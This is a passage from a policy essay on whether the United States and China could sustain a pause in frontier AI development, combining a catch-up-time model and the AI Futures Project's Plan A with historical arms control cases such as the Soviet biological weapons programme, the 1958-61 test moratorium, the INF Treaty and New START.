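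Protecting models from copying may help as much as restricting chips. In the simplest version of the model, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. In the main version, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Both measures would also help a leader that wanted to pause alone, because neither requires China's consent.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

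The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a pause more than three times as long as Gan's main example can support. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, develop AI slowly until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause for five years and restart in 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation rather than a prediction. If the two governments did not intervene, superintelligence would arrive in the scenario in 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen describes the plan's aim as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

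Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regime for regulating AI the linchpin of the plan. Each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it was doing so, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with the plan's lead author. They estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a site like Horinger, which Epoch AI thinks cost $6.4 billion, that would be $6 million to $64 million. If these estimates are right, monitoring is cheap compared with what is at stake, and Gan's invented cost may be much too high. However, Gan's figure covers only money and equipment, and neither estimate accounts for the secrets a military gives away when it lets a rival inspect its data centres.

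If compute doubled every six months during a five-year pause in Gan's model, each country would finish with about a thousand times as much compute as it had at the start, and could do research 32 times as fast. Under Gan's equations, a follower that was six months behind would then catch up in about one month. Monitoring would remain worthwhile only if its cost fell to roughly a sixth of the baseline figure.

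But in Gan's model, the follower breaks out with its whole research programme, which would use about half of a country's AI chips. Plan A's inspectors would track 98.5% of chips, so a secret project could use only the other 1.5%. With that limit, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 22 months at the start of the pause and 4.6 months at the end. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the agreement would hold until about month 49 of 60. If the countries were equally capable and a 12-month lead would be decisive, it would hold until about month 43. Tracking chips therefore brings the agreement close to lasting Plan A's five years, though a secret project would probably catch up faster than these estimates if researchers kept finding more efficient algorithms during the pause.

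Rodriguez and Cox also report the authors' view that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with visible projects. This argument is good when applied to the years of slow development before 2035, but weaker for the pause, when the visible projects stop advancing and a secret one needs only to reach a fixed target. During the pause, the argument depends on how soon inspectors find the secret project and how quickly the visible projects restart.

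The plan might also make rivals more alike. It aims for "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely", in words quoted by Axios, and for public research. Both would reduce the danger that one company or government dominates, but they would also shrink the lead that protects the leader from a breakout.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that they believe would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. They say that later advances in AI or in how developers build it could make the halt less effective.

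Negotiators could allow for this from the start by requiring inspectors to detect violations faster each year, or by scheduling the restart before the response window gets too short. They could also limit how many new chips each country installs during the pause. In Gan's model, catch-up time would stop falling if compute stopped growing. But each country would then have to forgo new chips that it also wants for its economy and armed forces.

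## What happened when states stopped first

Estimates of how long a pause could last depend on guesses about how a rival would behave. Some evidence comes from the several times governments have given up weapons or weapons tests without a reliable way to check that their rivals would do the same. The rivals' responses ranged from massive cheating to prompt and mostly genuine cooperation.

### Biological weapons, 1969

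On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced every kind of biological warfare. His order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined American work to defensive research, but still allowed scientists to study offensive uses where they needed to know what to defend against.

Nixon gave up very little. In an analysis that October, National Security Council staff described biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and probably redundant in an all-out nuclear war, and concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility". The agents also decayed, so the government had to keep replacing them. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, opposed keeping a full capability. Nixon also had a political motive, since the Vietnam War had increased public criticism of these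 programmes (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*).

The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years and let American and foreign reporters watch. But the CIA violated Nixon's order by secretly keeping a small supply, including 100 grams of anthrax. Nixon may not have known about the supply, which Senate investigators revealed in 1975.

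Britain had meanwhile proposed a treaty. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators wrote the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. A few months earlier, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme grew to 40 or 50 facilities, including factories that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

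The best account of why Moscow did this is Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo (the Communist Party's top decision-making body), wanted money for genetic engineering. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine. Ovchinnikov's ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought that a country with so many nuclear weapons didn't need germs, much the same argument that had persuaded Washington. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had only pretended to stop and had moved the work into universities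 and private companies.

Some of this is inference, because the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret and the scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed were not senior enough to have seen them. But the interviews show that the KGB told the programme's staff American offensive research was continuing and the Soviet Union had to keep up. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew this was false. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money for weapons they wanted.

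American openness did little to change this. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. The FBI and the Army had also undermined the American case by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports, for more than a year after Nixon's announcement, that a secret offensive programme continued. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

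Historians have not settled how much damage the false reports did. In their joint history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought a false belief about American production had probably led the Soviets to make more anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg told Congress two years later that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true, since a government that had already decided to cheat might have cheated more because of what it believed about its rival.

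Western governments had a strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, but Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. Western governments got proof only in October 1989, almost 18 years after the decision to expand the programme, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but the officers in charge kept their jobs and Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to inspection.

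Giving up biological weapons probably did the United States little harm. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, so American restraint did not create it. The National Security Council's staff had already judged that retaliating with germs would achieve nothing. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for Soviet intercontinental missiles. The bombers that would have carried the weapons could reach Europe and China but, in the United States, only Alaska. Because the convention banned the weapons, Moscow had to keep them secret and could not use them to deter anyone.

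### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear testing on its own, which put the United States under great political pressure, according to Burr and Montford (2003) in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. The United States kept testing through the summer. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. All three countries then hurried through more tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union abandoned its original halt after only about six months. The joint moratorium began in November.

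Fallout from the tests had frightened people around the world, and Eisenhower worried that other countries saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He also had a military reason to stop. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe had told him that the United States would probably be ahead in nearly every weight class of nuclear weapon by the end of 1958. Bethe later added that American laboratories could make better use of a long halt because they understood more about how their weapons worked. A country that is ahead can gain from a halt that preserves its lead, but this also gives the country behind a reason to end the halt.

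The three governments never agreed on inspections, and their promise not to test weakened. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By early 1961 the Joint Chiefs and the Pentagon wanted to test again, and some American officials suspected that the Soviets were already testing in secret, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of official documents, records that in early August President Kennedy approved larger laboratory experiments and the White House asked for a standby plan to resume testing.

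The Soviets were much further along. They announced on 30 August that they would resume testing, and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. A US official, Dr Scoville, later told colleagues that the Soviets had probably been preparing the logistics since the spring, and that their design work had continued vigorously since 1958. The minutes, in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, show that the officials worried most that even a treaty would not stop Moscow from preparing another series of tests. In late October the Soviets exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

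A Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that his country had resumed testing because it could not let the United States keep its lead. That matches what Bethe's panel had told Eisenhower. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his own military, and the Berlin crisis was at its height. The White House (1961) called the Soviet announcement "a form of atomic blackmail" and expressed complete confidence in the size of the American stockpile.

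Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and they began within about two weeks. The first American test in the atmosphere came on 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets had resumed testing. The delay was partly political, because Kennedy did not want a mushroom cloud over the United States and Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, hesitated to lend him Christmas Island in the Pacific. But Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that underground tests were a poor and slow substitute for atmospheric ones.

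Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how much ground the United States had lost. The Joint Chiefs wanted to test in the atmosphere as soon as possible, while Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought the country would be safe without atmospheric tests. Wiesner had the better argument about deterrence, because existing American weapons still worked. The political damage was clearer. By October 1961 Seaborg opposed any new moratorium without controls, and that autumn the administration rejected an Indian proposal at the United Nations for a ban without inspections.

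The halt also postponed many tests instead of preventing them. The three nuclear powers had carried out 231 atmospheric tests from 1953 to 1958, or about 39 a year. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, including underground ones.

### Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991

The most successful example began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. A coup against Gorbachev had failed the month before, and the Soviet Union was falling apart with thousands of such weapons spread across republics that might soon be independent. Washington wanted Moscow to bring them under secure control. It also no longer had much need for its own short-range weapons in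 Europe, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance they were meant to stop, had dissolved in July.

Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls the approach "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States acted on its own but challenged the Soviet Union to take comparable steps. Only the proposals for talks and a formal treaty needed Soviet agreement. Bush told Gorbachev and America's main allies just hours in advance, which probably helped because opponents in Washington and Moscow had no time to organise. By the end of the next day, all American bombers were off alert for the first time in over 30 years, according to Koch's earlier study of the same title (2012).

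Gorbachev responded with similar cuts on 5 October, eight days after the speech, and Yeltsin added more in January 1992. By the middle of that year, Moscow had moved its tactical weapons from the other republics to Russia, which was what Washington had wanted most. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, its largest drop over any period that short, although it might have shrunk considerably anyway as the Cold War ended.

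Nobody inspected any of this, so other governments could see that the weapons had left the republics and the ships but could not check how many Russia had destroyed. American officials later concluded that Russia had not kept all its promises. They usually estimate that Russia has 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads, compared with about 200 American ones. This imbalance seemed tolerable in the 1990s, when Russia was weak and NATO had much stronger conventional forces. It looks worse now that Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine. Even so, bringing thousands of weapons home from a collapsing state was probably worth the imbalance.

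### Landmines, 2025

A state can also stop, keep its promise for years and then change its mind. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all joined the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, although Russia never did. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines by the end of 2015. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made giving up mines look riskier, and the war showed how effectively minefields could slow an advancing army.

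On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the region. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

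The dates follow from the treaty's requirement of six months' notice. A state that is at war when the six months end remains bound until the war is over. This rule is meant to keep states from leaving when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a worried government a reason to leave before it is attacked. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, so the threat did not force these governments to leave.

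All five gave notice instead of cheating. No enemy attacked them while they had no mines, so their main cost is buying or making new ones. If Russia had invaded Finland in 2022, Finland might have lost much more.

### How close these cases come to self-improving AI

The table compares the four cases with pausing development of frontier models and with withdrawing AI that armed forces already use. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

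| What the state stopped | Its value to that state | What covered the gap | How fast a rival could gain | How easily the state could restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low | Nuclear weapons | Slowly, with no decisive advantage in 18 years | Slowly, after destroying stocks and converting laboratories |
| Nuclear tests | High, but the United States was ahead | The existing stockpile | Within months, from new designs | In two weeks underground, nearly eight months in the atmosphere |
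| Tactical nuclear weapons | Low and falling | Long-range nuclear weapons and conventional forces | Slowly, by keeping more warheads | Quickly for bombers on alert, slowly for destroyed warheads |
| Landmines | Low at first, higher after 2022 | Other weapons and allies | At once, because Russia never stopped | After six months' notice and new purchases |
| Development of frontier models | High and probably rising | Existing models and nuclear weapons | Possibly within months | Quickly, if researchers and chips stay in place |
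| Military AI in use | From slight for paperwork to high for cyber operations | Older software and trained people, where they remain | At once, if the rival keeps its own | In months, if the Pentagon's replacement of Claude is a guide |

Governments mostly gave up weapons they considered dispensable at the time. These cases are therefore weak evidence about frontier AI, which the Pentagon wants in every part of its forces, and they do not refute the argument that stopping unilaterally amounts to disarmament. They are more relevant to particular uses of AI. A weapon that rewrites its own software could have effects that are hard to predict and control, as the National Security Council's staff found with biological weapons. An armed force could refuse such a weapon for purely military reasons, whatever its rivals did.

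Nuclear weapons made three of the four halts much safer. Neither Soviet biological weapons nor Soviet nuclear tests in 1961 threatened the American deterrent. A state that paused AI development would also keep its nuclear weapons, so only an extraordinary lead by a rival could leave it defenceless. If superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal, none of these cases would be comparable to an AI pause.

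The Soviet biological programme is more worrying as an example of how long cheating can go unnoticed. The United States learned the truth after 18 years, which was not too late because the programme had not produced a decisive weapon. In Gan's main example, a follower that secretly resumed AI development would catch up within a year, so a defector who came forward in the second year would be too late. A large training run is at least harder to hide than a germ laboratory, which looks much like a vaccine laboratory, though better algorithms would make training easier to hide.

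The Soviets wrongly suspected that American companies and universities had taken over the Army's germ weapons work. A similar suspicion about AI would be much more reasonable, because companies build the frontier models that armed forces use. If the Pentagon closed its own AI programmes while those companies carried on, Beijing would have good reason to doubt that America had stopped. Exempting safety research from a pause could cause the same trouble as Nixon's exemption for defensive research, which allowed work that an outsider could easily mistake for preparation to attack.

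The test moratorium is the closest parallel to an AI pause, because scientists on both sides kept working and only the decisive experiments stopped. The Soviets accumulated designs for almost three years and then tested them in a rush. Stein-Perlman fears AI developers would do the same with better algorithms. An AI leader would also have to respond to the end of a pause faster than Kennedy did. In Gan's example, a leader that needed nearly eight months to restart would be too late once the pause had lasted about 15 months, and the moratorium lasted 34. Kennedy knew at once that the halt was over, because Moscow announced it and nobody can hide a large explosion in the atmosphere, but a secret training run would give no such warning.

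Bush's approach in 1991 would be the easiest to copy. Without waiting for a treaty, a government could withdraw the AI system it trusted least, announce it publicly and challenge its rival to do the same. The offer would not include the chip restrictions that made Amodei's proposal easy for Beijing to reject.

But Gorbachev had his own urgent reasons to bring his weapons home, and the rivalry that had produced them was ending, while Washington and Beijing are still competing. They would be most likely to match each other's steps on systems that both already feared losing control of. The rest of the world would also find it much harder to see that a model had been deleted than that a bomber had left its alert area.

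## What made negotiated arms limits possible

In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev made their cuts without a treaty, but a treaty can also define what counts as cheating and who may check for it. The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin set out the idea behind such treaties in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, which describes arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, who share an interest in making war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for.

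The American-Soviet agreements of 1972 fit this idea well, according to Cameron (2020). One froze the two sides' long-range missile launchers at roughly equal strength, and the other banned nationwide missile defences, so neither side could strike first and escape retaliation. But governments also use arms control to gain an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that President Nixon's negotiators combined them in the treaty on missile defences.

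### Why rivals seldom accept inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the obstacle to arms control is what inspections reveal besides compliance. A state can prove it isn't cheating by admitting its rival's inspectors, so fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why agreements are rare. But an inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Inspection therefore has to be thorough enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state could exploit it in a war or an arms race. If no level of inspection does both, the rivals keep arming, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

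In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that cheats spends k on a secret programme, which succeeds in a given period with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the rival detects it with probability τ. The cheating state gains G from succeeding rather than being caught, and the two states together save S by avoiding a race. If later payoffs count as much as immediate ones, the agreement can deter cheating when (λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k.

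If S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%, the rival needs at least a 33% chance of detecting the programme. If λ doubles to 20%, it needs at least an 88% chance. These numbers are invented, but AI that speeds up research would raise λ in much the same way. A state that could safely allow the inspections needed for a 33% chance of detection might be unable to safely allow those needed for 88%.

Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. Saddam had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded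 in 2003. A government that refuses to open a classified data centre might similarly be protecting war plans rather than hiding a training run, and its rival could easily make the same mistake.

States have often avoided the problem by limiting only what they could watch from outside. Negotiations to freeze nuclear missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos much easier to count.

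### Where AI falls

Civilian use adds to the difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, rated 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
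|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: agreements with several ways to verify them | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspection |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and modern drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control, and they think inspectors can't tell its military applications from its civilian ones. An armed force can adopt a civilian model within days, as the Pentagon did with Gemini. They suggest that states regulate what rivals do with AI instead of what AI they have, although a violation would then be discovered only after the damage was done. Kreps and colleagues propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, which would require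 the distinction that Vaynman and Volpe think inspectors can't make.

This pessimism applies best to agreements that would restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have avoided the problem by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, though nobody tried. Such a ban would have been easy to check but expensive for their economies. A pause on all large training runs is similar, because inspectors would need to tell large runs from small ones, not military from civilian ones. They could do part of this by counting chips, without reading anyone's code. A pause is therefore closer to nuclear technology in the table, while an agreement to withdraw only military AI would stay in the dead zone.

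### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side listed its missiles and launchers and their locations, and by June 1991 both had destroyed them all. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers and the United States 846 missiles and 283 launchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Each side could keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems from the missiles it destroyed. An AI agreement that counted only chips would leave a similar gap, because a state could surrender its chips and keep its models.

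Satellites couldn't verify the ban, because the launchers were small and moved around, often at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. US officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen too much of American stealth technology, radar and factories.

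In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled for less. Each side could permanently watch the gate of one missile factory. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile that partly resembled a banned one. American inspectors lived nearby and could scan containers leaving the plant. The scans let them check for banned missiles without learning how the permitted one worked. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to listed sites over 13 years. Inspectors began work in July 1988, almost eight years after talks began, and the scanner wasn't ready until 1990. Rivals who want to pause AI may not have eight years, but they could use the same principle and inspect with a device that checks one fact and reveals little else.

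It is hard to know what made agreement possible, because so much changed between 1983 and 1987. Coe and Vaynman give most of the credit to the new inspection plan. The Council on Foreign Relations article credits Gorbachev's conclusion that his country could no longer afford the race. Vaynman argues in a later book that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Workable inspections were probably necessary, but we can't tell from this case whether they would have been enough without the other changes.

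Inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty had specified. Vaynman and Volpe explain that both sides wanted to limit how long the other could study their bases. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. By the American account, Russia tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile one, and the tests together showed that it could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. Russia denied breaking the treaty. The Trump administration also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles, and the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Continuing inspections after 2001 might not have exposed the 9M729, because inspectors could visit only listed sites.

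### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no inspectors. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 of his country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction. Five countries then agreed to fixed tonnage limits on their fleets. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, added limits on heavy cruisers for three of them.

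| | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers, 1922 | No total | No total | No total | No total | No total |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | No total | No total |

Japan had wanted 70% of the American total in capital ships but got 60%. Its planners assumed a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be one and a half times as strong as the defender's. At 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for American and British promises not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also read the Japanese negotiators' instructions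 and knew Japan would settle for 60%.

Governments could check limits on battleships through spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The same governments failed to limit armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian aircraft to bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain feared inspectors would discover that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard".

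The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on how many a country could build, so navies shifted their competition to large cruisers. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, and countries did not agree to limit cruiser totals until 1930. Kaplan expects something similar if AI companies accept a limit on perplexity and put their efforts into reinforcement learning.

Many Japanese officers considered the ratio a humiliation. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, well over the old limit of 35,000. The other navies had two years' warning, plus the years it took to build the ship. A state that left an AI agreement could do far more damage within its notice period.

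### Do only equals agree?

Chris McGuire, a former American arms control official, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that two countries agree to limit strategic arms only when they are at overall parity or one of them has concluded that it can't win. He says this was true of every past bilateral agreement. The equal limits in SALT II (1979), START (1991) and New START (2010) are examples of parity, and the INF Treaty is an example of the other condition. If McGuire is right, a joint pause in AI has poor prospects for now, because it would hold China behind the United States while China still believes it can catch up.

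The naval treaty fits the claim better than its unequal ratios suggest. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted a 60% ratio largely because Japan couldn't afford to outbuild the United States. Britain, which had long had the largest navy, accepted equality with the Americans for much the same reason. The United States would probably have won a building race, but it accepted limits too, partly because Congress didn't want to pay for one. Even a likely winner may accept limits if winning costs too much. In an AI race, the danger could be a stronger reason to accept limits than the cost.

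The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is even more unequal. Five countries could keep nuclear weapons, while every other member promised never to get them and agreed to inspections. McGuire's claim doesn't strictly cover the treaty, because it isn't bilateral. But West Germany and several other members could probably have built a bomb, and they accepted a lasting disadvantage before anyone had beaten them. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and many already had American protection. Vaynman and Volpe found that West German officials also saw a benefit in inspections, because Moscow would have less reason to attack a country that it knew had no bomb. China doesn't depend on American protection, so it would be much harder to persuade to accept a similar disadvantage. The treaty is a better model for an agreement in which Washington and Beijing stop other countries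 from building the most dangerous AI.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best counterexample to the idea that arms limits require parity, though McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* counts it as a case of parity. The treaty banned both superpowers from testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, when the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Moscow had not given up the race, and later overtook the American total. Both countries could accept the ban because they could still test underground. They had also come close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba nine months earlier, and McGuire treats that crisis as the event that made agreement possible.

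A treaty with equal limits can also favor one side. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that START was a victory for the American idea of stability, not a compromise with the Soviet one. That would move START from McGuire's first group to the second. If a treaty can change groups so easily, it is hard to imagine one that would prove the claim wrong. The claim is a fair summary of what usually happens, but it doesn't show that unequal rivals can't agree. If Vaynman and Volpe are right about the dead zone, parity wouldn't be enough either, because equal rivals would still have trouble checking each other's AI.

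### Widening the lead first

McGuire advises the United States to tighten export controls until its AI lead over China grows from eight months to 18 or 24, and only then to negotiate. In the meantime, the two governments could hold talks strictly about safety. McGuire thinks that an agreement signed now would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it. With a larger lead, the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and punish it, and China would have reason to settle before it fell further behind.

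The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* lists agreements that seem to support building up arms before negotiating limits. For example, the 1972 treaty on missile defences followed American funding for such a system, and the INF Treaty followed the deployment of new American missiles in Europe. But the Soviet negotiators walked out when those missiles arrived in 1983, and the INF Treaty was not signed until four years later, under a different Soviet leader.

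The United States may not have that much time with AI. A lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month. Even if export controls stopped Chinese progress completely, the United States would need 10 months to extend its lead from eight months to 18, and 16 months to reach 24. If the controls halved China's speed, it would need 20 and 32 months, respectively. The United States would have to keep racing throughout, so the plan offers little to anyone who thinks the next two years are the dangerous ones.

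A very large American lead might also frighten Beijing into sabotage instead of talks. McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models 4 times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect a government that far behind to consider sabotage.

McGuire reports that leading Chinese military writers believe arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. When an American visitor to Beijing mentioned American-Soviet nuclear cooperation, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. People who believe this are unlikely to see the INF Treaty as a reason to negotiate from weakness. Japan's departure in 1936 also suggests that a weaker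 state may keep an unequal bargain only until it thinks it can do better.

Other writers disagree about whether any deal with Beijing could work. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject any agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* because they expect Beijing to cheat.

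### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which stayed under covers that hid their design. Both countries stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them, so the limits stayed in place for almost six more years without inspections. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

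President Putin offered to keep respecting the main limits while the two sides negotiated a new agreement, but his offer didn't bring back the inspectors. President Trump rejected it, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Just after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. By late September, a Kremlin spokesman was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

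Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their statement, published in full by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention limits or inspections. Renshaw and Hunnicutt point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that the statement sets no date for the dialogue to start. According to Reuters, Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply.

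Russia accepted American inspectors for three decades and shut them out when relations collapsed over Ukraine. An AI agreement that depended on inspectors could fail in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, when each side most needed to know what the other was doing. The American refusal is harder to interpret. Washington objected mainly to a deal that left China out, and a joint pause in AI would include China. But it also did not try to negotiate a replacement, which suggests that it may not value inspections much.

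China has never let the United States inspect its nuclear forces, though it admits international inspectors to its chemical plants under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), China resists nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could make the same argument about its AI chips. A full declaration would show Washington how few China has, how many it smuggled and where they are. Britain kept inspectors away from its half-empty stores for a similar reason.

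## How states could bind themselves, and what they have accepted

Inspectors can report that a state has cheated, but someone else has to act on the report. The INF Treaty's dispute commission consisted of the treaty's own members, so when Russia denied the American accusation of cheating, no judge could settle the question. A commitment mechanism settles such matters beforehand, so a government tempted to cheat already knows what it would lose. Researchers have proposed quite a few of these mechanisms for AI, but governments have accepted hardly any.

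### Starting and ending a halt

Anthropic's conditional offer to pause left open what would start the pause, what would end it and who would resolve disputes. If the trigger is vague, a government that wants to continue can say the trigger hasn't been met, and nobody can prove it wrong. A measurable trigger would make continuing an open breach, and the government would lose some trust at home and abroad.

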